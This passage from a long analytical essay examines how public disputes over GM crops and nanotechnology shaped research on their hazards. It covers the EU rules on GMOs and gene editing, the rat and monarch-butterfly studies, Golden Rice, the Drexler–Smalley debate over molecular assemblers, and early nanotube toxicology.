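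The category "genetically modified organism" helped opponents hold a coalition together once they had an audience, but it doesn't explain how they gained one. The category had been in European law for six years before the shipments of GM soya arrived, and it covered microbes as well as crops. American activists used the same term with much less success.

Bauer and Gaskell study the audience through the press and public opinion. Their project covered fourteen countries, including Canada and the United States, tracing policy and newspaper coverage from 1973 to 1996 and surveying the public in late 1996. They argue that the soya shipments and Dolly the sheep might soon have faded from the news if concern had not been building slowly for two decades. They also see public resistance as a signal that something is going wrong with a technology, rather than as a defect in the public. They note that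 the industry had expected regulation to be the only hurdle to reaching the market.

Loss of trust after BSE fits the timing of the break better than anything else. Yet Austria banned a GM maize early in 1997, and some 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering that spring, although the country did not find BSE in its own cattle until 2001. A general distrust of regulators should also have affected drugs, but Europeans treated food and medicine differently. Perhaps patients trusted their doctors. They also stood to gain from the drug, whereas weedkiller-tolerant soya saved farmers money and offered shoppers nothing. That contrast explains why Europeans treated the two differently, but not the Atlantic divide, since American shoppers gained nothing from the soya either.

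Trade interests are easier to see on the American side. The 1986 framework called for countries to avoid barriers to trade in biotechnology products, and American companies had the most to sell. In Europe, the halt kept out American maize and gave local seed companies time to catch up. But Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed during the halt, because its farmers could not grow enough protein crops. The halt also blocked products from European companies, and French officials and farmers had at first supported the technology as a way to stay competitive. Commercial interests probably explain the exception for animal feed better than they explain the halt.

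The evidence suggests that several causes combined, and that the law mattered most after the European public had turned against GM crops. BSE and the unlabelled soya gave many Europeans a reason to object, and supermarkets made their objections costly for food companies. The directive gave national governments a vote they could use to act on those objections. Americans with the same objections had no comparable vote to influence. Trade then helped keep the division in place, because farmers elsewhere who wanted European customers had a reason to avoid GM seed.

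### Gene editing and the new European rules

Gene editing exposed the weakness of the 1990 approach. Tools such as CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made by new mutation techniques were subject to GMO law. A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that this law was unsuited to such plants. One difficulty was enforcing a rule based on how a plant was made, because laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation.

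The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, adopted on 17 June 2026, divides plants made with these techniques into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, judged by the size, type and number of changes to their DNA. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from GMO law. Its seed must carry a label, a public database must list it, and organic farmers may not use it, but food made from it needs no GMO label. Category 2 covers all other edited plants within the regulation's scope, which still need authorisation but face more flexible data requirements. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with remain under the existing GMO rules.

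This was only partly a move towards judging plants by their genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them, although the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presented it as one. Thirty-six years after the first directive, the breeding method still determines which plants can face special review. Suppose a third company edits a sugar beet so that its DNA is identical to that of the beet with the chemical mutation. The edited beet needs authorisation because legislators excluded tolerance to weedkillers from category 1, but the chemically mutated one still does not. Legislators acknowledged in the regulation's preamble that resistant weeds can develop "regardless of the breeding technique".

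The old division also persists. When the Council of the EU (2026) adopted its position in April, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, complained that "we don't know what it could do", according to the news agency TASR's *PM Fico*. His government has since brought a case at the Court of Justice. SAFE (2026), a consumer campaign group that supports the case, says the government argues that all edited plants are GMOs under the 2018 ruling. The campaign group GMWatch, in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, reports that German organic breeders have brought a separate case.

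As of December 2026, the regulation is in force but does not yet apply. The European Commission says it will apply from 17 July 2028, and must adopt detailed rules on applications and verification before then. Until that date, a gene-edited plant in Europe is still legally a GMO.

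## What happened to research on the hazards of GM crops after the sides had formed?

European opinion turned quickly against GM food once it reached the shops. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, reproduces surveys in which opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece between 1996 and 1999. Public funding for research continued, and by 2010 the European Commission had funded more than 130 projects on GMOs over 25 years. But a study's effect on the dispute depended heavily on who had planned it and how its results reached the public.

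### Two rat studies that hardened the sides

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats had grown poorly and had weaker immune responses after eating GM potatoes. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects. Nobody was selling them, and Pusztai had not yet published the experiment. The institute suspended him within days, took control of his data and did not renew his contract. Opponents of GM food saw him as a silenced whistleblower, while many scientists thought he had frightened the public with unchecked results.

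Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen published part of the work in *The Lancet* in October 1999. For ten days, groups of six rats had eaten GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin added. The third diet could separate the effect of the lectin from any effect of the genetic modification. Ewen and Pusztai reported that raw GM potatoes changed the lining of part of the small intestine in a way that the added lectin did not. They suggested that the inserted DNA, or the act of inserting it, might be responsible, in which case other GM crops might have the same problem.

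The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had already reviewed the available data that June and found flaws in the experiment's design, execution and analysis. The GM potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in their nutrients, so the rats might have been reacting to that difference rather than to genetic modification. Raw potato is also a poor diet for rats, and six animals is a very small sample.

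These are good reasons to draw no conclusion from the experiment and to run a better one, but the institute had ended the project. In 2007 Morten Poulsen and colleagues published a 90-day European study of rats that ate rice engineered to make the same lectin. They saw several differences, none of which they considered harmful. They had not included a group that ate ordinary rice with added lectin, although Pusztai's much-criticised experiment had included an equivalent group nine years earlier. They concluded that without such a group their design could not establish whether the rice was safe.

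Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, reported a longer experiment in September 2012, which had followed 200 rats for two years. Some ate NK603, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, in one of three amounts, and half of these groups ate maize that had been sprayed with Roundup. Others drank water containing Roundup. Each sex had nine treated groups and one control group, with ten rats in each. Séralini's team said that treated rats died earlier and developed more tumours, and published photographs of rats with very large ones. Journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to promise not to consult other scientists about it.

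The rats belonged to a strain that often grows tumours in old age without any treatment. If half of untreated females develop one within two years, the chance that at least seven in a group of ten will do so is about 17 percent, even on harmless feed. With nine treated groups, the chance that at least one group reaches seven is about 82 percent. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex in a group, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judged Séralini's design and analysis inadequate.

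Kenya banned imports of GM food two months after Séralini's paper appeared and kept the ban until 2022. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but called the results inconclusive. Séralini's supporters replied that journals do not normally retract papers for being inconclusive, and pointed out that the journal had recently given an editorial post to a former Monsanto scientist. Another journal republished the study in 2014, and by then each side could cite the episode as proof of the other's bad faith.

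Public funders paid for three sets of follow-up trials, whose results came out between 2014 and 2019, long after the photographs. The European project GRACE fed rats an insect-resistant maize, MON810, for 90 days and for a year. The French project GMO90+ tested both MON810 and NK603 for six months. The European project G-TwYST fed NK603 to rats for two years, with 50 animals of each sex per group in its cancer study. None of the trials found harm that the researchers attributed to the maize. GRACE and G-TwYST also published their plans in advance and invited critics to comment. The results are strong evidence against Séralini's claim about NK603, though they don't show that every future GM food will be safe.

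### How the monarch question got an answer

Bt maize makes a bacterial protein that kills caterpillars that eat the plant. Its pollen can blow onto milkweed, the only food of monarch caterpillars. In *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae* (1999), Losey, Rayor and Carter reported that caterpillars on leaves dusted with Bt pollen ate less, grew more slowly and died more often than those on leaves with ordinary pollen or none. The Independent reported that nearly half had died. Losey received about 60 calls from journalists, according to The Scientist's *Bt or not Bt ... Transgenic Corn vs. Monarch Butterflies*, and the editor of *Nature* had to assure reporters that the paper was peer reviewed.

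The experiment established a hazard but not a risk, because the researchers had not measured how much pollen they put on the leaves and the caterpillars had nothing else to eat. It still exposed a gap in what American regulators had examined. Bt maize was designed to kill caterpillars, so harm to other butterflies and moths was foreseeable, but according to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, the regulators had looked mainly at endangered species, such as the Karner blue butterfly.

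A second study, *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen* (Hansen Jesse and Obrycki 2000), made the worry harder to dismiss. It found that 20 percent of caterpillars died within 48 hours on milkweed naturally dusted with Bt maize pollen in a field, compared with 3 percent on leaves without pollen and none on leaves with ordinary pollen.

Researchers from government, universities, companies and environmental groups then planned the next studies together. The Agricultural Research Service, the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture, and a consortium of biotechnology companies each contributed $100,000. The five people who chose which projects to fund included Eric Sachs of Monsanto and Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry. At a workshop in Kansas City in February 2000, participants agreed on which questions mattered most. They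 also standardised many of their methods so that they could pool data from different states and Canada.

Researchers needed to know how much pollen harms a caterpillar and how often caterpillars encounter that much. The answers could have raised or lowered concern. Many monarchs unexpectedly turned out to lay their eggs inside maize fields and not just along the edges, which made the danger look greater. But pollen samples sometimes contained ground-up anthers, the part of the flower that produces pollen, and these held far more of the toxin. When researchers sieved them out, the harm disappeared, which made the danger look smaller. The anthers could explain high death rates in some laboratory tests, but they less obviously explain deaths on leaves that the wind had dusted with pollen.

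The Agricultural Research Service gives these figures for the main measurements.

| Measurement | Pollen grains per square centimetre of leaf |
|---|---|
| Lowest amount with toxic effects, most Bt maize | More than 1,000 |
| Average on milkweed inside maize fields | About 170 |
| Edge of fields in Ontario, just after peak pollen | 78 |
| Edge of fields in Nebraska | 6 |
| Amount with some harmful effects, Bt 176 maize | 10 |

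The exception was Bt 176, the earliest type of Bt maize. *The usefulness of a mathematical model of exposure for environmental risk assessment* cites measurements showing that its pollen held roughly 12 to 79 times as much toxin as MON810 pollen. In *Assessing the impact of Cry1Ab-expressing corn pollen on monarch butterfly larvae*, Stanley-Horn, Dively and colleagues (2001) found that caterpillars exposed to only about 22 grains of Bt 176 pollen gained 18 percent less weight than those exposed to other Bt pollen. Farmers never planted Bt 176 on more than 2 percent of American maize land, and it was already going out of use. If it had been the popular type, the same research would have led to a much more worrying conclusion about the risk to monarchs.

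The team published its papers together in 2001. In their risk assessment, Sears, Hellmich and colleagues (2001), in *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations*, called the effect of the types then on sale "negligible". But the team had mostly tested short exposures. Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004), in *Effects on monarch butterfly larvae*, went on to expose caterpillars for the whole time that maize sheds pollen. Quemada (2006), in *Session VI*, summarises how the exposure and toxicity figures then fitted together. Survival to adulthood fell by 23.7 percent among exposed caterpillars. From the overlap between maize fields, monarch breeding and the pollen season, researchers estimated that 2.4 percent of the population would meet such a dose. Multiplying the two gives the share of monarchs at risk:

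0.024 × 0.237 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent

The estimate is small but not zero, and it depends on how much Bt maize farmers plant. Sears and colleagues assumed that Bt maize covered 19 percent of the maize-growing area. If farmers planted four times as much of the same maize, exposure would rise about fourfold.

Partisans still misdescribe the case. *GMO corn kills monarch butterflies*, from the plant scientist Wayne Parrott's laboratory, lists the 1999 paper as the original of the "GMO junk science papers". The flaws it lists are mostly real, but the paper prompted the studies that measured the risk. Specialists have continued to disagree about details, such as how sharply deaths rise with the dose, without reopening the wider dispute. In Europe, where most data on sensitive butterflies are missing, EFSA's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report* calls the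 risk from MON810 largely hypothetical but still advises a gap of 20 metres between the maize and protected habitats.

### The British farm-scale evaluations

Britain ran a larger test. In the late 1990s its official wildlife advisers feared that weedkiller-tolerant crops would leave farmland birds with too little to eat. Companies agreed to hold off commercial planting while the government paid for trials. The political fight therefore helped create the research, although some people involved in the fight also tried to stop the trials. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists tore up maize at one of the sites, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage.

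Researchers used about 60 to 70 fields for each of four crops: beet, maize, spring oilseed rape and winter oilseed rape. They split each field in two. One half had a GM variety that tolerated a broad-spectrum weedkiller, and the other had an ordinary variety that the farmer managed in the usual way. They counted weeds, seeds and insects in both halves. Splitting the fields kept the soil, weather and farmer the same for both varieties.

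In the results published in 2003, the GM halves of the beet and spring rape fields had fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies. The GM maize had more weeds and more of several kinds of insect than ordinary maize. The GM halves of the winter rape fields, reported in 2005, also had fewer bees and butterflies.

The difference between the crops came from the weedkillers. GM beet let farmers kill nearly every weed with one product, while most farmers of ordinary maize used atrazine, which was even harsher. The difference did not depend on genes moving from the crop into wild plants, the danger many protesters had in mind. When the European Union withdrew atrazine, a reanalysis found that the advantage of GM maize would probably shrink but not vanish.

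The trials did not reconcile the opposing sides, but they changed a government decision. Britain refused to support the beet and spring rape and approved the maize, with conditions, in March 2004. Bayer, which had developed the maize, withdrew it within weeks, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic. The trials gave officials evidence of a quality they had rarely had on how a crop would affect wildlife, and it also applied to ordinary farming.

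### What campaigners found and what both sides neglected

StarLink was a Bt maize that the American authorities had approved in 1998 as animal feed but not as human food. Its protein broke down slowly in heat and digestion, as some food allergens do. The approval relied on farmers and grain merchants to keep the two supplies apart. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in supermarket taco shells. The manufacturer's tests confirmed it, and companies recalled more than 300 products.

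Government scientists tested blood from 28 people who thought StarLink maize had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to its engineered protein. Expert advisers cautioned that the test could not rule out an allergy. StarLink is not known to have injured anyone, but opponents had found a failure that companies and regulators had missed, and anybody with the right equipment could check their claim. The EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone.

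Weeds resistant to weedkiller got much less attention. Companies and regulators mostly argued about whether the inserted gene made a plant unsafe, while campaigners mostly argued about contaminated food, gene transfer and corporate control. Resistance arises from how farmers use the crop, because the few weeds that survive repeated spraying produce the next generation. In 1997 Monsanto scientists argued in the journal *Weed Technology* that resistance to glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, was unlikely to become common. By 2000 horseweed in Delaware's GM soya fields was surviving glyphosate, and other weeds later became resistant too. Companies responded with crops that also tolerate older weedkillers. One of these weedkillers, dicamba, drifted on to neighbouring fields and damaged millions of acres of soya in 2017.

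Insect resistance was handled better than weed resistance because organic farmers had an early reason to worry about it. They spray Bt bacteria as a natural insecticide and stood to lose it if insects became resistant. In 1999, Losey and colleagues cited a Union of Concerned Scientists book about saving Bt. The EPA required farmers to plant refuges of ordinary maize or cotton near the Bt crop. Susceptible insects survive in the refuges and mate with the rare resistant ones, and most of their offspring die when they eat the Bt crop, provided its dose of toxin is high enough. American farmers faced no comparable rule for weeds. Refuges delayed resistance but did not prevent it everywhere. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues counted three cases by 2005, and 26 by 2020, in which resistance had reduced a Bt crop's usefulness.

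Weedkiller-tolerant crops may also have harmed monarchs more than Bt pollen did, by letting farmers clear their fields of milkweed, which monarch caterpillars eat. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser, who had both worked on the 2001 pollen studies, estimated in 2012 that milkweed in the American Midwest had declined by 58 percent between 1999 and 2010, and monarch production there by 81 percent. Other researchers dispute how much of the butterfly's decline this explains, and some think the decline began decades before GM crops. The public argument had been about whether Bt pollen poisoned caterpillars, and few people had asked whether GM crops would reduce their food supply.

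### The 2016 report and its critics

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review by a committee of 20 that had considered more than 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe to eat than foods from other crops, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It did call resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Supporters had promised that genetic engineering would make crop yields grow faster, but the committee found little sign that it had done so in the United States.

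The committee based its assessment of health effects partly on a comparison of North America and western Europe. North Americans had eaten GM foods since the mid-1990s and western Europeans had eaten very little, but rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease and several other conditions had not diverged in a way that suggested harm. Such a comparison would reveal a large, common effect but could miss a small or rare one. The committee acknowledged that many animal-feeding studies had been small, but it thought the evidence as a whole was reassuring.

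Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board for recombinant DNA, was among the best-known dissenters. He was analysing official assessments of GM field trials as early as 1992, according to Tufts University's *Publications*. In a 2015 article he called the consensus on the health effects of GM crops "illusory" and cited 26 animal studies that had reported harm or uncertainty. That year Angelika Hilbeck and others published a statement, with about 300 signatories, that also denied scientists had reached a consensus. In 2017 Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 members of the National Academies' committee on GM crops had financial conflicts of interest that its report had not disclosed. The Academies rejected the charge, saying the members had complied with their policy.

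The conflicts deserved disclosure, but they do not show that the committee misread the evidence. The number of studies is also weak evidence of their quality, and the two-year trial of NK603, published after Krimsky's article, found no harm. His complaint about how scientists treated those who reported unfavorable findings has more support, as does a related complaint about access to seed for research. In 2009, 26 American insect specialists told the EPA that seed companies' contracts prevented independent research on many important questions, and the companies later agreed to loosen them. In that case, ownership of the seed obstructed hazard research independently of the dispute between the camps.

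Some critics had always objected to GM crops for reasons other than food safety, so rat studies could not settle their disagreement with supporters. NC State's *Lessons from the GE Crop Debate* argues that the early promises went unmet and that opposition reflected wider views about farming and society more than misinformation.

### Golden Rice

Opponents of GM crops may also have blocked benefits. Golden Rice has added genes that let the grain make beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version in 2000, and the claim that it could save a million children a year appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that delays to Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life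 in India over the previous decade.

That estimate assumes the rice could have been in use from about 2002. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that a person would have needed to eat implausible amounts of it, and scientists at the company Syngenta did not report a much richer version until 2005. The benefits also depend on how many people eat the rice and how much of the vitamin they absorb. In a 2006 study, Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that the rice could reduce India's burden of vitamin A deficiency by 9 to 59 percent.

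The developers then crossed one engineered line into local varieties, but in field trials the resulting plants yielded less than the rice farmers already had. Indian researchers later found that the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene involved in growth. The developers switched to another line, GR2E, and had to repeat much of the work. Because the rice still grew badly in 2013, it could not have saved many children in 2003.

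The quarrel did add to the delay. In August 2013 protesters uprooted a trial plot of Golden Rice in the Philippines. Supporters also blame the rules for GM crops, which made it expensive to change lines once testing had begun. A trial in China found that the rice was a good source of vitamin A for children, but the journal retracted the paper in 2015 because of failures in obtaining consent, not errors in the measurements. In 2019, The Financial Express' *Golden Rice awaiting food safety clearance* noted that researchers still had not shown how much the rice would help in practice.

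The Philippines was the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. The developers applied for field trials there in February 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals' *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038*. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) dates the growing permit to 21 July 2021. In October 2022 the farmers' network MASIPAG and Greenpeace Southeast Asia took the government to court. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit on 17 April 2024 and halted commercial propagation of both Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice, which had developed the rice with the IRRI, appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025. The ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

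The court's standard is hard for hazard research to meet, because no experiment can give full certainty about any crop. It also affects the benefits of GM crops unevenly. Filipino farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of GM maize in early 2025, while a rice for malnourished children and an eggplant that needs less insecticide stayed off the market.

Opposition clearly accounts for the time Golden Rice has lost in the Philippines since April 2024, but it explains less of the delay elsewhere. The developers applied for approval in Bangladesh in November 2017, and in 2024 The Business Standard's *Despite opposition, GMO may be the way forward* still reported only that approval had recently seemed close. The campaign group GRAIN's *Golden Rice in the Philippines* praised the Bangladeshi regulators for taking their time.

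A similar argument has begun over another crop. The Philippines approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc in April 2026, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports objections about health, biodiversity, farmers' debts, poverty and corporate ownership of seed, although two public institutes, PhilRice and the IRRI, developed this rice as well.

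## Did the quarrel over self-replicating machines delay research on nanoparticle hazards?

The term "GMO" had lumped very different crops together, and "nanotechnology" covered things with even less in common. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He meant building objects with molecular assemblers, imagined machines that would hold molecules in exact positions so that they reacted as planned. By 2000 most scientists and officials used the word for any work with structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, including particles that companies were already adding to sunscreen.

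Each meaning came with its own danger. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably build another assembler. Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, producing about 68 billion replicators (2^36). In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they first ran out of materials. This fear became known as "grey goo".

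Nanoparticles cannot multiply, and the concern about them is one of ordinary toxicology. Cutting a cube one micrometre wide into cubes ten nanometres wide gives the same amount of material a hundred times as much surface, which is where a solid reacts with living tissue. Very small particles may also enter cells or pass from the lungs into the blood. A person could reasonably dismiss "grey goo", the fear of runaway self-replicating machines, and still want sunscreen containing nanoparticles to be tested for safety.

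### The argument over assemblers

*Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) traces much of the public alarm to an April 2000 essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that people should give up some research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics because its products might copy themselves out of control. Drexler had described the same danger but thought it manageable. The number of articles mentioning nanotechnology in one large database of the popular press rose from 183 in 1999 to more than 1,750 in 2003. By then Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a nanotechnology catastrophe, was a bestseller.

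Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied the main passages to a mailing list. Smalley called his first objection the "fat fingers" problem. An atom's bonds depend on all the atoms around it, so a machine that adds one atom must also control its neighbours. He assumed the machine would need a separate arm for each atom, and the arms would not all fit into a space about one nanometre wide. His second objection, "sticky fingers", was that the atom would cling to the arm that carried it, so the arm often could not release it in the right place.

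Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and the three that followed. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together and let them bond, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell structures that build proteins) do. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that if stickiness were a fundamental barrier, ribosomes could not work either. The ribosome example is a good answer to the claim that no molecular assembler can exist. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, which showed that atoms do not always cling to the tool.

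Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry and used the example against Drexler. He wrote that enzymes work only in water and so could not build steel or a silicon crystal. An assembler that used enzymes could therefore make little beyond the materials of living things, while one without them would need chemistry that nobody knew. Smalley offered his agreement about enzymes as one half of this dilemma, but the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented it as a concession. Smalley overstated the need for water. Chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents, though their discovery does not provide a way to make steel.

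Drexler then described his system as a desktop factory in which conveyors would carry molecules and positioning devices would press them together. It would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. Because molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions would never start. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, designers could change the conditions or choose another product.

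In his last letter, Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but seldom the desired one. He argued that an enzyme surrounds the molecules and guides them through a particular sequence of positions, which a simple arm cannot do. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

The rest of the dispute depended on the length of that list, and neither man had the experimental evidence to settle it. In 2006 reviewers from the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast or accurate such a factory might be, and recommended experiments. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the review, although the reviewers also found that errors become more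 likely as a self-assembled product grows more complex. Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler, which supports Smalley's argument that building one would be difficult more than his claim that it was impossible.

The two men also argued about the effect of frightening people. Drexler accused Smalley of calling assemblers impossible in order to protect research funding, and predicted that false reassurance would lead to a backlash. Smalley had just read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Yet both men thought the benefits of nanotechnology were almost limitless and wanted the government to fund more research. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the exchange as part of a struggle over whose research counted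 as nanotechnology and who could speak for the field.

### How the field's promoters distanced themselves

The US government started its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with $270 million a year, and was spending $961 million by 2004. A brochure for the public promised "unprecedented control over the material world". Joy's essay came out a few months after the brochure, and promoters had to defend their large promises while rejecting warnings of equally large dangers. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey 2005) notes that the programme distanced itself from Drexler's assemblers and emphasised medicine, materials and computing, where products might arrive soon.

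Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that chemistry alone does not explain why scientists attacked Drexler and Joy so hard. If runaway replicators were possible, it would be sensible to stop some lines of research. Most scientists found stopping unthinkable, so they had a motive to believe that replicators were impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that they are speculating, and such a motive would not make Smalley's chemical objections wrong.

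Congress had its own dispute over assemblers while writing the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as soap does when it forms a film. An opinion article in *The New Atlantis*, sympathetic to Drexler, complained that this made the study useless because chemists had already achieved self-assembly. According to the article, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president mocked the people who objected as "denizens of their mom's basements".

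Despite the lobbying, Congress also ordered a study of responsible development in the law, and listed self-replicating machines and their release into nature among its topics. The promise of assemblers still appealed to politicians. Representative Michael Burgess of Texas welcomed a move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

### The campaign over particles

The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought GM seeds under an earlier name, took up the hazards of nanoparticles in 2002. Its *No Small Matter!* (2002) described a meeting at the EPA that March, where researchers said that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of laboratory animals and could get into living cells. Attendees also heard that nanoscale carbon might be the best thing since sliced bread or "the next asbestos". The group called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production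 of new nanomaterials while governments set up a public process to evaluate them.

Enthusiasts for assemblers were no more receptive to a moratorium than the industry was. The Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* carried the mock byline "from the ban-it-first-ask-questions-later dept."

The campaigners then combined the two fears. In January 2003 their report *The Big Down* repeated the call for a moratorium on new materials and, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003), also demanded an end to all research on molecular manufacturing. Officials and other observers told the magazine that the report raised important questions but was flawed. That April the ETC Group (2003) extended its call for a moratorium to laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles. Taken literally, this would have stopped the experiments that could show whether the particles were toxic,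 at least until governments had agreed on safe practices.

Journalists also combined the fears. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* put Joy, Crichton and the ETC Group under one headline, although the ETC Group's concerns included toxic materials already on sale. A reader who thought grey goo absurd could easily have dismissed all three.

The British government took a different course and, in June 2003, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Two months earlier, newspapers had reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, a phrase he later said he had never used. The academies' working group included an environmental campaigner, a consumer advocate and a specialist in lung disease as well as physicists and engineers. It consulted widely and published its report in July 2004.

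The working group put self-replicating machines in an appendix, where it said there was no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future. It found that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks, but it was concerned about loose particles and tubes that people might breathe in or that might escape into the environment. It rejected a moratorium but recommended that factories and laboratories treat such particles as if they were hazardous, that regulators treat the nanoscale form of a chemical as a new substance, and that the government pay for a dedicated research centre. Ministers accepted much of the analysis but not the proposal for a centre. In 2007 the government's own science advisers found that Britain had spent an average of only about £600,000 a year on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon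 or just a landmark?* (2009) collected reflections on the report's influence five years after publication.

### How much money went to health and safety

In November 2006 Andrew Maynard, a physicist who specialised in airborne particles, and 13 other scientists set out a research agenda in *Nature*. They wanted instruments to measure exposure in air and water within three to ten years, reliable toxicity tests within five to fifteen, and models to predict harm within ten. Researchers were to work out within five years how to assess a material from manufacture to disposal, and governments were to organise the research programmes within twelve months. The scientists feared that worries about harm, whether justified or not, would hold nanotechnology back unless somebody produced trustworthy information.

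The agenda also indicates how little anyone could measure. A factory inspector in 2006 had no practical meter that could tell engineered particles from diesel exhaust, so more money alone could not have produced quick answers.

The American government reported spending $37.7 million on health and safety research in 2006, just under 3 percent of its nanotechnology budget. Two reviews, using different standards, found that this figure was too high. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington where Maynard was chief scientist, counted only projects whose main purpose was to understand risks and got $13 million, or about 1 percent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the same year and found that about one in five of the reported projects did not belong in the category.

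The 2003 Act set no minimum for safety research. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, including about $25 million, or 0.7 percent, for the EPA. Other agencies also paid for toxicology, so the EPA's share was not the whole safety budget. Reported spending on health and safety grew to more than $100 million a year by 2012, over 5 percent of the total.

### Long nanotubes and asbestos

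Some carbon nanotubes are long, thin and durable, like the asbestos fibres that cause disease. Asbestos is dangerous largely because of the shape of its fibres. Scavenger cells swallow and remove short fibres, but they cannot enclose a fibre longer than themselves. Cells that try to do so die or keep releasing chemicals that inflame the surrounding tissue. If the fibre is also thin enough to reach the deep lung and durable enough to stay there, the inflammation can last for decades and lead to cancer.

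Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues, including Maynard, tested this reasoning in a study published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in May 2008. They injected small groups of mice in the abdomen with 50 micrograms of test material. Two samples contained long nanotubes and two contained short or tangled ones. Other mice received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres, carbon soot or only the carrier liquid. The comparison could separate the effect of shape from the effect of carbon.

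Within a week, the long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells around material the body cannot remove. The short asbestos, the short or tangled nanotubes and the soot caused little of either. The researchers injected the abdomen because its lining resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma.

The pilot study left large gaps. The mice did not inhale the nanotubes, so the study could not establish whether workers would inhale enough long tubes, or whether the tubes would travel from the lungs to the surrounding lining. It lasted seven days and did not look for cancer. Japanese researchers had reported mesothelioma in mice a few months earlier, but they had used a much larger dose and a strain bred to develop tumours easily.

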